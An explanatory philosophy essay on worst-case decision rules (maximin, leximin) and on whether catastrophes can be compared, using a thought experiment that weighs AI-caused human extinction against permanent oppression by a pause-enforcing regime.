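# Near-ties, vagueness and incomparability among catastrophic worst cases

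## What does a worst-case rule have to compare?

Decision theory is the study of how to choose between options whose results are uncertain. Its standard method is to multiply the value of each possible outcome by its probability, add up the products for each option, and choose the option with the highest total. This method is hard to apply when nobody can put a credible probability on the outcomes. For such cases, decision theorists have proposed rules that rank options by their worst possible outcomes. These rules need no probabilities, but they do require comparing one bad outcome with another, which can be hard when the outcomes are catastrophes of different kinds.

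### Maximin

The best-known worst-case rule is maximin, short for "maximize the minimum". Someone applying it finds the worst possible outcome of each option, then chooses the option whose worst outcome is least bad (Mandle 2015, *Maximin rule of choice*). The rule owes much of its fame to the political philosopher John Rawls, who used it in *A Theory of Justice* (1971) to argue about which principles people would choose for their society if they did not know their own place in it.

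Rawls did not think maximin was a good guide to choice in general, and an example in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* shows why. One option is worth 7 or 6, depending on how things turn out, and another is worth 15 or 5. Maximin selects the first because its worst outcome is 6 and the other's is 5. It would still select the first if the 15 were 15,000.

Defenders of the rule therefore restrict it. The philosopher Stephen Gardiner, drawing on Rawls, would apply it only when the likelihoods are unknown or very insecure, the chooser cares little for gains above the minimum that maximin guarantees, the rejected options have unacceptable outcomes, and every outcome considered is realistic. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that the guaranteed minimum must itself be acceptable. Buying insurance fits these conditions well. When every option could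 end in catastrophe, there is no acceptable minimum to secure, so anyone who uses maximin there needs a different justification from Gardiner's.

Maximin requires only that, for any two outcomes, the chooser can tell whether the first is better than the second, worse, or equally good. The chooser doesn't need to know how much better or worse it is. Sven Ove Hansson's example of a dying lake illustrates this. Nobody fully understands why the lake is dying, and the authorities can either add iron acetate or do nothing. One scientific opinion is that the iron will save the lake, another is that the lake will recover anyway, and a third is that it will die whatever anyone does. The iron would also harm land animals that drink the water, though this is less serious than the death of the lake. Hansson scores the lake's death at −12 and the harm to the animals at −5. The worst result of adding iron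 is then −17, a dead lake and sick animals, while the worst result of doing nothing is −12. Maximin therefore selects doing nothing, and it would do so on any scores that put a dead lake with sick animals below a dead lake alone.

Other rules for the same situation need more information than maximin, which uses only the order of the outcomes. Minimax regret measures how far each option could fall short of the best option available in the same state of the world, and selects the option whose largest shortfall is smallest. It therefore needs cardinal scores, meaning numbers whose differences carry information. With Hansson's scores, the largest shortfall is 5 for adding iron and 7 for doing nothing, so minimax regret favors adding iron. If the harm to the animals changes from −5 to −7, the outcomes stay in the same order, but the largest shortfalls become 7 for adding iron and 5 for doing nothing,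 so minimax regret favors doing nothing.

The lake example is also convenient because its two worst outcomes are easy to rank, since one is the same as the other with an extra harm added. Nobody has to compare a dead lake with a very different kind of outcome.

### Leximin

If two options have equally bad worst outcomes, maximin permits either, even when one of them is better in every other state of the world. Leximin, or lexicographic maximin, adds a tie-breaker. For options with the same number of possible outcomes it works as follows:

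1. List the outcomes of each option from worst to best.
2. Compare the two worst outcomes. If one is better, choose the option it belongs to and stop.
3. If the worst outcomes are exactly equal, compare the second-worst, then the third-worst, and stop at the first difference.
4. If the lists match all the way down, choose either option.

The name comes from the way a dictionary orders words, where the second letter matters only if the first letters are the same. Rawls used the same method in his theory of justice, comparing the second-worst-off groups in two societies when the worst-off groups fare equally well. *Minimizing Maximin*, a 1979 paper, extends it to ties in choice under ignorance.

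Suppose a farmer must choose between barley and millet with no idea what the summer will be like. Barley yields 2 in a dry summer, 7 in a mild one and 4 in a wet one. Millet yields 9, 3 and 2, respectively. From worst to best, barley's yields are 2, 4 and 7, and millet's are 2, 3 and 9. The worst yields tie at 2, so leximin compares the second-worst, 4 and 3, and selects barley without comparing the best yields.

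Leximin, like maximin, works from an ordering of outcomes. In *Decision-Making Under Ignorance with Implications for Social Choice*, the economist Eric Maskin (1979) proved that leximin is the only rule that meets a certain list of conditions. One of them, ordinality, requires the choice to stay the same under any rescoring that keeps the outcomes in the same order. Squaring all the farmer's yields gives 4, 16, 49 for barley and 4, 9, 81 for millet, and barley still wins at the second step. Another condition rules out choosing an option when a rival is at least as good in every state of the world and better in some. Maximin can violate that condition when worst outcomes tie, which is a good reason to want a tie-breaker.

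A drawback of the tie-breaker is that its choice can change when a state is split. If we divide the dry summer into "dry and hot" and "dry and cool", with the same yields in both, barley's list becomes 2, 2, 4, 7 and millet's becomes 2, 3, 9, 9. The second-worst outcomes are now 2 and 3, so leximin switches to millet, although nothing about the crops or the weather has changed. Splitting a state this way doesn't affect maximin's choice. In Maskin's theorem, leximin satisfies only a weakened form of the requirement that splitting a state should not affect the choice. Anyone who uses leximin therefore has to settle the list of outcomes beforehand.

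### Building or pausing advanced AI

Consider a choice between building advanced AI and pausing its development. Each option has two possible outcomes.

| Option | Worst outcome | Second outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Build | E: AI causes human extinction | 30 |
| Pause | O: the regime that enforces the pause oppresses the whole world permanently | 20 |

The outcomes scored 30 and 20 are both far better than either catastrophe. E and O have no scores because the question is how they compare.

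Both catastrophes come from the existing debate, in which people dispute how likely each is and how the worst outcomes of the two courses compare. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, argue for a halt led by the United States and China, chiefly because they think AI far more capable than humans could wipe humanity out. They grant that their halt "creates some pathways for authoritarian risk", but think the present course creates more of that risk. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, says that neither path is risk-free. One of the dangers he lists for a pause is that enforcing it could require a strong apparatus of control and push the future toward totalitarianism. Toby Ord's typology, reproduced in the EA Forum's *Existential catastrophe*, classes both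 human extinction and unrecoverable dystopia as existential catastrophes, but that does not make them equally bad.

The example is simplified. A real pause might fail and end in extinction anyway, and building AI might also lead to permanent oppression. Real options also have far more than two outcomes, and there is no agreed way to count them, which matters given what happened to the farmer. Giving each option two outcomes, with a different catastrophe as the worst, is the simplest setup that makes the choice depend entirely on comparing E with O.

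Leximin is easy to apply when that comparison has a definite answer. If E is worse than O, leximin selects pausing, because its worst outcome is less bad. If O is worse than E, it selects building. If they are exactly equally bad, leximin compares the second-worst outcomes and selects building, because 30 exceeds 20. Maximin agrees with leximin when one catastrophe is worse, but permits either option if they tie.

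Leximin's choice depends on whether the tie is exact. Suppose that E is worse than O, and that a series of progressively milder versions of E converges on O along some numerical scale. Leximin selects pausing for every version in the series, however small the remaining difference, but selects building once the difference vanishes. Maskin's conditions for maximin include continuity, which forbids this kind of jump by requiring that an option chosen all the way along a converging series still be permitted at the limit. Maximin satisfies continuity because it permits both options once the tie is reached. Leximin violates it, and the conditions that single out leximin do not include it. So a person who wants to let the 30 and the 20 decide has to establish that E and O are equally bad, not just close.

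### When no verdict is available

Many people who think about extinction (E) and permanent oppression (O) would hesitate to say that E is worse, that O is worse, or that the two are exactly equally bad. Their hesitation could have several explanations.

In a near-tie, one catastrophe is worse than the other, but only by a small amount on some scale. In a case of ignorance, one is worse or they are equal, but the chooser does not know which; learning more about life under the regime might settle it. Under vagueness, it can be indeterminate whether E is worse than O even for someone who knows every fact about both, because "worse" has borderline cases, just as an exact count of hairs does not settle whether a borderline man is bald. Parity is a fourth relation of value, which the philosopher Ruth Chang has proposed alongside better, worse and equally good. If E and O are on a par, they can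 be compared, but neither is better than the other and they are not equally good. If they are incomparable, no positive relation of value holds between them in the respect in which the chooser is comparing them.

Every comparison is made in some respect. In an example from Chang (2013), *Incommensurability (and Incomparability)*, two careers may be incomparable in well-being but comparable in economic security. Similarly, E is plainly worse than O in the number of people left alive, but O may well be worse in the amount of suffering that follows. The difficulty arises when the chooser asks which is worse overall, or in whatever respect is supposed to govern the decision.

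Unlike the other situations, a near-tie poses no problem for leximin. If E is slightly worse than O, leximin selects pausing. One may think it absurd for so small a difference to settle so large a question, and a tolerance band, which treats small differences as no difference, is one response. But that complaint makes sense only if there is a scale on which the difference is small. A bare ordering of outcomes contains no distances, so it has no near-ties. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy similarly notes that, in its own example, preferring a sure 6 to a gamble between 15 and 5 looks excessively cautious only if the numbers are cardinal and no important threshold lies between 5 and 6.

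When the chooser doesn't know which outcome is worse, leximin still has a correct answer, but the chooser cannot identify it. With vagueness, parity and incomparability, the problem lies in the comparison itself. These three are easy to confuse, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* separates vagueness from the other two by whether the comparative claims are false. If the comparison is vague, "E is worse than O" is neither true nor false. If E and O are on a par or incomparable, that claim is false, and so are "O is worse than E" and "E and O are equally bad". Philosophers call two items "incommensurable" when all three claims are false, whatever the explanation.

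A person who cannot rank extinction against permanent oppression may not be able to tell by introspection why she can't. She may be ignorant of which is worse, the comparison may be vague, or the two outcomes may be on a par or incomparable. Chang describes how philosophers have offered these as rival accounts of the same hard cases, along with Derek Parfit's suggestion that some comparisons are merely imprecise.

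The standard formulation of leximin excludes parity and incomparability. Maskin assumes that the chooser has a complete ordering of outcomes that real numbers can represent, so for any two outcomes, either one is better or they are equally good. Step 2 of the procedure applies if one worst outcome is better than the other, and Step 3 applies if they are equally good. If E and O are on a par or incomparable, neither step applies, and the procedure stops before comparing the 30 and the 20.

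## When are two catastrophes exactly equally bad?

Leximin compares the 30 and the 20 only if extinction (E) and permanent oppression (O) are exactly equally bad. Some bad outcomes tie exactly, but the usual reasons for such ties are hard to find here, and a well-known argument from the philosophy of value suggests that E and O are not equal.

### Where exact ties come from

A tie is easiest to establish when both options have the same worst outcome. Suppose E is worse than O, and a pause might collapse, after which AI causes human extinction anyway. Extinction is then the worst outcome of both pausing and building, but the tie is exact only if the two extinctions match in everything that matters. If the pause lasts ten years before it collapses, people get ten years of life that they would have lost if AI had killed them at once. Extinction after a pause is then slightly less bad, and leximin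 selects pausing for that reason alone.

Different outcomes can also tie through symmetry. In *Sophie's Choice*, an example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a Nazi concentration camp guard forces a mother to choose which of her two children will live, and both will die if she refuses. The philosopher Walter Sinnott-Armstrong calls such dilemmas symmetrical because the same consideration counts equally strongly on both sides. E and O have no such symmetry, because extinction is bad mainly for the lives it ends or prevents, while permanent oppression is bad mainly for what it does to people who go on living.

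A third source of ties is a scale with only a few grades. If an official rates outcomes as minor, serious or catastrophic and draws no distinctions within a grade, E and O both count as catastrophic and therefore tie. Ord's category of existential catastrophe would have the same effect if someone used it as the bottom grade. But extinction today and extinction in ten years would also get the same grade. Anyone who thinks those ten years matter has to treat the grades as approximations of a finer ranking, in which two outcomes with the same grade may be unequal.

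### The small-improvement argument

The legal philosopher Joseph Raz imagined a person who could have a successful career either in law or as a clarinettist. It seems wrong to call either career the better one. If they were equally good, a slight improvement to the legal career would make it better than the musical one. Chang (2002), in *The Possibility of Parity*, makes such an improvement in a similar example by adding $1,000 to the lawyer's salary. Someone torn between law and music would normally still be torn after hearing about the $1,000, so it seems wrong to call the better-paid legal career better than the musical one. The original careers were therefore not equally good.

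The general form of the argument is as follows:

1. A is neither better nor worse than B.
2. A+, a slightly improved version of A, is better than A.
3. A+ is not better than B.
4. Therefore, A and B are not equally good.

All the comparisons have to be made in the same respect. Comparing A+ with A as legal careers but with B as careers in general would break this rule.

The conclusion also depends on the assumption that anything better than one of two equally good things is better than the other too. Similarly, if Ann and Bob are exactly the same height, anyone taller than Ann is taller than Bob. The assumption about value is missing from the list, but Raleigh makes it explicit in *The Argument From Small Improvement is a Red Herring*, and Rabinowicz (2009), in *Incommensurability and Vagueness*, considers it a conceptual truth.

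The argument was originally about preferences. According to Raleigh's history, the idea of slightly improving one of two options when someone seems indifferent between them goes back to the statistician Leonard Savage in 1954. Savage did not use it to defend incomparability. In *The Foundations of Statistics*, Savage (1972) considers a theory in which some acts are incomparable, which might capture "introspective sensations of indecision or vacillation", but guesses that it would prove a blind alley. R. Duncan Luce published a version of the argument in 1958 and credited it to Howard Raiffa. In Ronald de Sousa's 1974 version, a woman seems indifferent between her virtue and $1,000. She prefers $1,500 to $1,000, so if she were really indifferent, she would also prefer $1,500 to her virtue. She does not, so de Sousa concluded that the alternatives are incomparable.

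In the 1980s, philosophers applied the argument to value itself. In Parfit's example, two poets and a novelist are competing for a literary prize. Suppose the novelist is neither better nor worse than the first poet, and the second poet is a little better than the first. It doesn't seem to follow that the second poet is better than the novelist. Sinnott-Armstrong used the argument to compare conflicting moral requirements. Raz called the possibility of a one-sided improvement "the mark of incommensurability". Chang, who named the "Small-Improvement Argument", considers it the strongest existing argument for incomparability but thinks it establishes something weaker.

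### Extinction ten years later

Let E+ be the same extinction ten years later, and suppose nobody foresees it in either case. The argument needs three judgments: that neither E nor O is worse than the other, that E+ is better than E, and that E+ is not better than O. Anyone who accepts all three must deny that E and O are equally bad, because if they were, E+ would also be better than O.

Judging that neither E nor O is worse is a stronger claim than saying that one can't tell which is worse. People who care only about how many humans are left alive, or only about preventing suffering, will probably reject it, because they already think that one catastrophe is worse. It is most plausible to someone who gives weight to both concerns and concludes, after thinking it through, that neither outweighs the other.

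It is much harder to deny that E+ is better than E, since E+ gives people ten more years of life. But children would be born during those years who would never have existed under E. Rabinowicz discusses a common intuition that adding a person at any level of well-being within some range makes the world neither better nor worse, and someone with that intuition might wonder whether the births complicate the comparison. We can avoid the problem by stipulating that nobody is born in the extra decade, so the whole benefit goes to people who were already alive.

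It is less clear that ten years is a *small* improvement. For 8 billion people, it adds up to as much as 80 billion years of life, or a billion lives of eighty years each. Whether that is small depends on what we are comparing. If we compare harm to people now alive, someone who would otherwise have lived another forty years regains a quarter of the years E would have taken. A person who could not rank E and O in that respect might well decide that E+ is better than O. If we also count everything humanity could have gone on to do, the decade matters far less. If humanity would otherwise have lasted another million years, ten years would be one part in 100,000 of that time.

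The argument does not require the improvement to be small, but a small one makes it easier to believe that the improvement leaves neither catastrophe worse than the other. Anyone who finds ten years too long can therefore choose something shorter. Even one extra day for everyone adds up to about 22 million years of life, so a better test is one extra hour for one person, followed by the same extinction. If E and O were exactly equally bad, that hour would make extinction the less bad of the two.

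If E and O tie exactly, leximin selects building. If one of the regime's prisoners then suffers for one hour less, O becomes less bad than E and leximin selects pausing. Many people will find this absurd, but they might be objecting to either of two things. They might object to such a small difference deciding such an important choice, which is the usual complaint about near-ties and is compatible with E and O being equal. Or they might deny that one hour less of suffering makes O less bad than E. The small-improvement argument depends on this second objection.

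The judgment that E+ is not better than O is likely to survive careful thought in many cases. E and O are hard to compare because it is unclear how much it matters that humanity has no future, and how that weighs against an endless future of oppression. Delaying extinction by ten years does little to settle either question. But someone who had thought of the decade as a detail might reconsider on learning that it contains a billion lifetimes. The judgment is more secure when the delay is a single hour.

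It also helps to run the test in the other direction, by making one item slightly worse. *Small amendment arguments* shows that the small-improvement argument is one of three possible arguments of its type, all with the same conclusion. If extinction ten years *sooner* is still not worse than O, then E and O are not equal, because anything worse than one of two equals is also worse than the other. Someone who hesitates just as much after changes in both directions has better evidence against a tie than someone who has tried only one direction.

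The small-improvement argument also assumes that anything better than one of two equals is better than the other. Raleigh points out that a person could reject this assumption instead. Someone who is sure that any two things are either ranked or equal can accept all the judgments about E, E+ and O, infer that E and O are equal, and conclude that the assumption is false. Raleigh also mentions an experiment by Messerli and Reuter which suggests that most people's judgments in hard cases do violate it. The argument can therefore persuade only people who already find the assumption more credible than the belief that everything is ranked or equal.

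People who want to use leximin have their own reason to keep the assumption. Suppose E and E+ each tie with O, but E+ is better than E. Add a third option, building later, whose two outcomes are E+ and 10. Leximin ranks building later above building now, because E+ is better than E. It ranks building now above pausing, because their worst outcomes tie and 30 exceeds 20, and pausing above building later, because their worst outcomes tie and 20 exceeds 10. Each option ranks below one of the others, so leximin identifies no best option.

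### The width of the unsettled zone

We can measure how far E and O are from an exact tie by varying the size of the improvement. Suppose a woman compares O, permanent oppression starting now, with the same extinction after longer and longer delays. She judges extinction neither better nor worse than O if it happens immediately, after ten years or after a thousand years. If it happens after a million good years, she judges it better than O. The delays for which she finds neither outcome better form an unsettled zone at least a thousand years wide.

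If E and O were exactly equal, the zone would contain a single point, immediate extinction, and any delay would make extinction the better outcome. Two different delays can't both produce a tie with O, because the longer one is better than the shorter. John Broome makes the same point about adding people to the world, as Rabinowicz explains. If adding a person is neutral at several levels of well-being, neutrality can't mean that the world with the extra person is exactly as good as the world without. The world is better when that person has higher well-being, so worlds with two different levels can't both be exactly as good as the original.

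The zone should have limits, because extreme versions of the two catastrophes are easy to compare. Chang notes that even when two kinds of thing are very different, a pitiful example of one is usually worse than a superb example of the other, so a series of small changes can usually settle the comparison. For example, a world regime that permanently bans one harmless hobby is a very mild form of oppression, and almost anyone would prefer it to immediate extinction.

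The width is measured in years of delay, not in badness. Ten years may matter a great deal to people who would otherwise die tomorrow and hardly at all after a million years of history. We could also hold E fixed and vary how harsh the regime is, which would give a width in different units. The width indicates how much E or O would have to change before the comparison had an answer. If the zone extends a thousand years beyond E, learning that extinction would come fifty years later than expected doesn't help someone applying leximin.

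The small-improvement test can show that two catastrophes are not exactly equally bad, but it cannot show that they are. If delaying one catastrophe by ten years makes it less bad than the other, a shorter delay might not. Even if every improvement makes it less bad, the two might not be equal. Raz allowed that two options might be neither ranked nor equal even when anything better than one is also better than the other.

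### Perhaps we just don't know which is worse

The philosophers Donald Regan and Christopher Gowans doubt that we should take people's judgments at face value, as we have so far. Regan thinks a fully rational person facing a hard case would never conclude that neither option is better, only that she is uncertain how they compare.

Ignorance would also explain the hesitation. Suppose you hold two sealed boxes and can't tell which is heavier. Someone slips a coin into the left one, and you still can't tell. That doesn't show that neither box was heavier before, or that their weights are incomparable. Likewise, E could be much worse than O, or much less bad, and ten years of delay would not reveal which.

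Chang's reply begins with a case in which there seems to be nothing left to find out. You taste a sharp, pungent cup of coffee and a soothing, fragrant cup of jasmine tea, and you judge that neither tastes better to you. A slightly more fragrant cup of the tea would taste better than the original tea, but not better than the coffee. If you are merely ignorant of how the two drinks compare, then either one tastes better to you or they taste exactly equally good, and you can't tell which even though you have just tasted both. That is hard to believe. The philosopher Jeff McMahan suggested that your memory of the coffee might fade while you drink the tea, so Chang offers another case in which you compare two dresses hanging side by side.

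This shows at most that in *some* comparisons, neither item is better and the two are not equal. Chang acknowledges that a skeptic could accept the point about drinks and still insist that we just don't know the answer wherever we lack this authority over it, as with careers or the justice of social arrangements. The comparison between extinction and permanent oppression is clearly one of these cases, because which is worse doesn't depend on anyone's tastes.

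Chang describes a committee that has to decide which of two philosophers, Aye and Bea, has shown more talent in her work so far. The members read everything, discuss it, collect opinions from around the world, and conclude that neither has shown more. Chang argues that they have positive evidence for this conclusion, and don't merely lack evidence for the alternatives. If they are wrong, and people in similar positions are repeatedly wrong, the skeptic must explain why.

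The reply is weaker for E and O than for Aye and Bea, because the committee has the complete writings but nobody has a full description of the regime. We can fix this by stipulating how harsh the regime is, how many people live under it and what they are allowed to do. Any remaining ignorance is then about value rather than facts. But agreement among careful people also supports the committee's verdict, whereas careful people disagree about extinction and oppression, and some are confident that one is worse. So a person who concludes that neither is worse should be less sure of it than the committee is of its verdict.

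Chang also has a version of the argument that does not rely on judgments about any particular pair. Her example uses careers and dollars, but the argument also works with hours of life. Take a long series of extinctions, each of which gives one person one more hour than the one before. The first is clearly worse than O and the last is clearly better. Assume that a single extra hour can never turn an extinction that is worse than O into one that is better. Then some extinction in the series must be neither better nor worse than O. It can't be equal to O either, because then half an hour more would make it better than O and half an hour less would make it worse, so a single hour would separate a worse extinction from a better one, which the assumption rules out.

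That argument shows that some possible extinction has none of the three relations to O, but it doesn't show that E is such an extinction, because E might lie outside the unsettled zone. The assumption about a single hour also resembles the premise, from an old puzzle, that removing one hair never makes a man bald, although Chang argues that the resemblance is superficial.

Even if the skeptics are right, leximin's tie-breaker gets little support. Someone who doesn't know whether E is far worse than O, slightly worse or less bad can't rule out an exact tie, but she has no reason to single out a difference of exactly zero. On a scale fine enough for an hour to count, a tie would be a remarkable coincidence. She therefore can't justify building by saying that the catastrophes tie and 30 is more than 20.

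But if the judgments about E, E+ and O are correct, E and O are not equal, and the argument leaves open how they are related. De Sousa took cases like this to show incomparability, and Chang thinks many are cases of parity. Espinoza (2008), in *The small improvement argument*, objects that the argument cannot distinguish incomparability from vagueness in words like "better" and "worse".

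## Is it only vague which catastrophe is worse?

Several philosophers think that hard comparisons, such as extinction (E) versus permanent oppression (O), are borderline cases of "worse than", much as some men are borderline cases of "bald". If so, E is either worse than O, less bad than O, or exactly as bad, but it is indeterminate which.

### Borderline cases of "worse than"

An adjective can be vague without its comparative being vague. "Tall" has many borderline cases, but "taller than" has hardly any, because it depends only on height. "Balder than" is vaguer because baldness depends on both how much hair a man has and how evenly it covers his scalp. If one man has more hair and the other's is more evenly spread, it can be indeterminate which of them is balder. Dorr, Nebel and Zuehl (2022), in *The case for comparability*, quote a similar example from Hans Kamp, in which Smith is less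 quick-witted than Jones but much better at solving mathematical problems. Both abilities count toward cleverness, but the meaning of "clever" doesn't fix how much each counts.

In a chapter of Andersson and Herlitz's *Value Incommensurability* (2022), John Broome illustrates the idea by comparing one reddish orange with a series of colors running from pure red to bluish purple. The colors at the red end are definitely redder than the orange, and those at the purple end definitely aren't. Some colors in the middle are neither definitely redder than the orange nor definitely not redder.

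"Worse than" can be vague in at least as many ways as "redder than". E is bad mainly because of lost lives and O mainly because of lost freedom, and nothing in the meaning of "worse" seems to determine exactly how much lost freedom is as bad as a given number of lost lives.

Broome's chapter relies on supervaluationism, a theory of vagueness that treats a vague word as a set of precise meanings, or sharpenings. A claim is true if it is true on every sharpening, false if false on every sharpening, and otherwise neither. Each sharpening of "worse than" puts all outcomes in one complete order, which we can call an admissible ranking.

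### A vague weight for freedom

Suppose E scores −100, and E+, the same extinction ten years later, scores −95. Let O score −100*w*, where *w* is the weight of lost freedom against lost lives. If *w* may be anything from 0.8 to 1.2, O's score may be anything from −80 to −120. Each value of *w* gives one admissible ranking.

| Value of *w* | E compared with O | E+ compared with O |
|---|---|---|
| From 0.8 to just below 0.95 | E is worse | E+ is worse |
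| Exactly 0.95 | E is worse | Equally bad |
| Between 0.95 and 1 | E is worse | E+ is better |
| Exactly 1 | Equally bad | E+ is better |
| From just above 1 to 1.2 | E is better | E+ is better |

E is worse than O at some weights and not at others, so "E is worse than O" is neither true nor false. The same goes for "O is worse than E". "E and O are equally bad" is not quite false, because they tie at a single point in the continuous range of weights, where *w* is exactly 1. Leximin selects pausing if E is worse and building otherwise, so its choice also depends on *w*.

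Some claims are true at every weight, including that E+ is better than E and that E is either worse than O, better than O or equally bad. The second claim is strange because it is true even though none of its three options is true by itself. Critics of supervaluationism consider this a serious defect.

The model also explains why small improvements rarely help. Raising extinction's score from −100 to −95 changes how it compares with O only if *w* is between 0.95 and 1, inclusive. Extinction would have to score above −80 to be better than O at every weight, and below −120 to be worse at every weight. The unsettled zone is the range between those scores.

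### What happens to the small-improvement argument

The argument against an exact tie used three judgments: neither E nor O is worse than the other, E+ is better than E, and E+ is not better than O. In the model, the first is true only if *w* is exactly 1, and the third only if *w* is 0.95 or less. The claim that all three are true is therefore false at every weight, even though no single judgment is.

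Someone could still accept each judgment by confusing "not definitely worse" with "definitely not worse". If E is not definitely worse than O, it doesn't follow that E is definitely *not* worse. We can restate the argument using only the weaker kind of claim: neither catastrophe is definitely worse, E+ is definitely better than E, and E+ is not definitely better than O. These claims are all correct in the model, but they show only that E and O are not *definitely* equally bad. One of the three ordinary relations could still hold between them.

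Espinoza argued that the mere possibility of this kind of vagueness defeats the small-improvement argument. Johan Gustafsson agrees that the argument fails (the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists him among the philosophers who think it doesn't rule out indeterminacy), but he rejects Espinoza's objection. There is good reason to require more than a possibility, since almost any premise about value might turn out to be vague, and we don't normally abandon an argument because one of its premises might be untrue.

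People's evidence for the premises would often be the same if the comparison were vague. Someone who thinks hard about E and O and can't call either worse would be equally unable to do so if "worse" had borderline cases. She therefore needs positive evidence that E is not worse, and people who compare extinction with oppression seldom have evidence as good as that of Chang's committee.

### Why vagueness might be enough

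Almost everyone accepts that words like "good" and "worse" are vague to some degree. Elson (2017), in *Incommensurability as vagueness*, argues that this vagueness can explain most of the puzzling features of hard comparisons. Andersson (2017), in *How It All Relates*, compares the rival explanations and concludes that one of the three standard relations (better, worse or equally good) holds in every hard case, although sometimes we don't know which and sometimes it is indeterminate which. If vagueness exists anyway and explains why we hesitate, we don't need to add incomparability or a fourth relation of value.

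This is an argument from simplicity, so it can't show that incommensurability is impossible. It also works only if vagueness explains the hard cases at least as well as rival explanations. Broome argues for two reasons that vagueness explains them better.

One piece of evidence for vagueness is that the unsettled zone seems to have degrees. The later extinction comes, the more favorably it seems to compare with O, even before it is definitely better. The weight model reproduces this. E is better than O when *w* is above 1, and E+ is better than O when *w* is above 0.95, so E+ is better than O at every weight at which E is, and at some others too. Broome would say that E+ is better than O to a greater degree than E is. But if E and E+ are both incommensurable with O, each is not better, not worse and not equal, and the extra ten years bring extinction no closer to being better than O. Broome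 admits that a defender of incommensurability could explain the degrees in some other way, so the evidence is inconclusive.

Broome's other reason is a puzzle about successive choices. Jean-Paul Sartre described a student in occupied France who was torn between staying with his mother and leaving to join the Free French Forces in Britain. In Broome's version, the student first turns down a fairly safe passage to Britain and stays. By the next day the safe route has closed, and he accepts a more dangerous one. He could have had the safe passage, so he has definitely made a mistake, but it is hard to say when. If staying is incommensurable with both passages, he never chose the worse of the two options in front of him.

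Broome considers several ways to explain the mistake without vagueness. The student's intention to stay might normally persist, he might have committed himself to his mother and so given himself a new reason to stay, or there might be a rule against circular preferences. Broome finds all of these too weak, since the student might reconsider. Vagueness explains the mistake more neatly, because on every admissible ranking either the safe passage is better than staying or staying is better than the dangerous passage. So the student definitely made a wrong choice, although it is indeterminate which one.

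We can check this with the weight model. Suppose someone gives up E+ for O, and then O for E. The first exchange is a mistake if *w* is above 0.95, and the second is a mistake if *w* is below 1. Every weight meets at least one of these conditions, so at least one of the exchanges is a mistake.

The puzzle gives vagueness only a modest advantage. A defender of incommensurability can say that the student broke a rule against making that *pair* of choices, even though each choice was permissible by itself. Broome also finds such a rule plausible.

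### The collapsing principle

In 1997 Broome had made a bolder argument. He claimed that vagueness and incommensurability cannot coexist, so that anyone who accepts that "worse than" is vague has to give up incommensurability. His argument relies on what he called the collapsing principle. Applied to "worse than", it goes as follows:

> If it is false that B is worse than A, but not false that A is worse than B, then it is true that A is worse than B.

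Broome meant the principle to hold for every comparative, including "better than" and "redder than". "Not false" covers claims that are true and claims that are neither true nor false. The idea is that if there is some case for calling A worse and none for calling B worse, that difference makes A worse.

To see how the principle threatens incommensurability, imagine a series of extinctions, each an hour later than the one before. Suppose that those in the middle of the series are incommensurable with O and that later ones are better than O. It is hard to believe that the change happens at a particular hour, so suppose that the boundary is vague. The argument then runs as follows:

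1. Choose an extinction, L, on the boundary. It is indeterminate whether L is incommensurable with O or better than O.
2. L is not worse than O in either case, so "L is worse than O" is false.
3. L might be better than O, so "O is worse than L" is not false.
4. By the collapsing principle, O is worse than L.
5. L is therefore definitely better than O, so it was not on the boundary after all.

The same reasoning applies to every extinction on either boundary. So the incommensurable stretch either begins and ends at an exact hour or doesn't exist. Broome considers exact boundaries implausible and concludes that, in the unsettled zone, it is only vague which catastrophe is worse.

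Philosophers have proposed many counterexamples to the collapsing principle. Elson's *Borderline Cases and the Collapsing Principle* (2014) describes one from Erik Carlson, in which Alf and Beth are equally good philosophers in every respect except that Alf is slightly better at rhetoric. Beth is clearly not the better philosopher. But it may be indeterminate whether rhetorical skill counts toward being a good philosopher, and then it is also indeterminate whether Alf is better. The principle implies that he is definitely better. Broome replied that Carlson had assumed the kind of indeterminacy that the principle rules out. Cristian Constantinescu proposed limiting the principle to comparisons in which it is settled which features count.

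Elson found a counterexample that neither reply can handle. One set of men is "settaller" than another if it contains more tall men. Set A contains ten tall men, set B ten tall men and one borderline case, and set C eleven tall men. A is definitely not settaller than B, but B might be settaller than A. The collapsing principle therefore makes B settaller than A, so the eleventh man in B is tall. By the same reasoning, C is settaller than B, so the same man is also not tall. Catastrophes can have this structure too, for example if only the number of deaths matters and two disasters are identical except that one also kills a patient on the borderline between life and death.

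Gustafsson's counterexample to the collapsing principle concerns two cavaliers who are alike except that one is definitely not bald and the other is borderline bald. Baldness definitely counts against a cavalier, so Broome's reply to Carlson doesn't apply. In *Does the Collapsing Principle Rule Out Borderline Cases?* (2018), Gustafsson denies that the principle leads to the contradictions Elson describes, but still finds it implausible.

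Broome now accepts that Elson has shown that the principle is not universally true. But he thinks Elson's examples are contrived and the principle may hold in ordinary cases, so it still gives some reason to reject incommensurability.

In *A more plausible collapsing principle*, Herlitz and Andersson (2018) defend a weaker version, which Carlson had also noticed. When the conditions of the original are met, the weaker version implies only that A is definitely either worse than B or equally bad. In the weight model, an extinction that scores −80 is better than O at every weight except 0.8, where the two tie. The original principle wrongly implies that this extinction is definitely better, while the weaker one correctly implies that it is definitely either better or equally bad.

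The weaker principle would still rule out a vague boundary around an incommensurable stretch, because something on that boundary might be neither better than O nor equal to it. But this makes the principle nearly as controversial as the conclusion it supports, and Broome sees no independent reason to believe it. Andersson had earlier defended the original principle against most objections in *Propping Up the Collapsing Principle* (2015), but warned of a stalemate unless someone finds a better argument for it. For now, the case for vagueness rests on its simplicity and on how well it explains hard comparisons.

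### An answer that nobody can know

According to epistemicism, a rival theory of vagueness, every borderline claim is either true or false, but we can never find out which. On this view, a man who is losing his hair becomes bald at an exact point, and nobody can know where it is.

An epistemicist holds that exactly one value of *w* is correct. Suppose it is 0.97. Then O scores −97, so E is worse than O and E+ is better than O. The ten-year delay reverses the comparison, although nobody could tell. On this view, someone who judges that E+ is not better than O doesn't know the ranking and wrongly concludes that there is none.

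Even if she learned more about the regime and understood the word "worse" better, she still could not discover that *w* is 0.97 rather than 1.03.

Epistemicism does not by itself rule out incommensurability, because there could be a range of incommensurable cases with exact boundaries that nobody can know. But if a hidden boundary between "worse" and "better" already explains why we hesitate, our hesitation gives us no reason to posit such a range.

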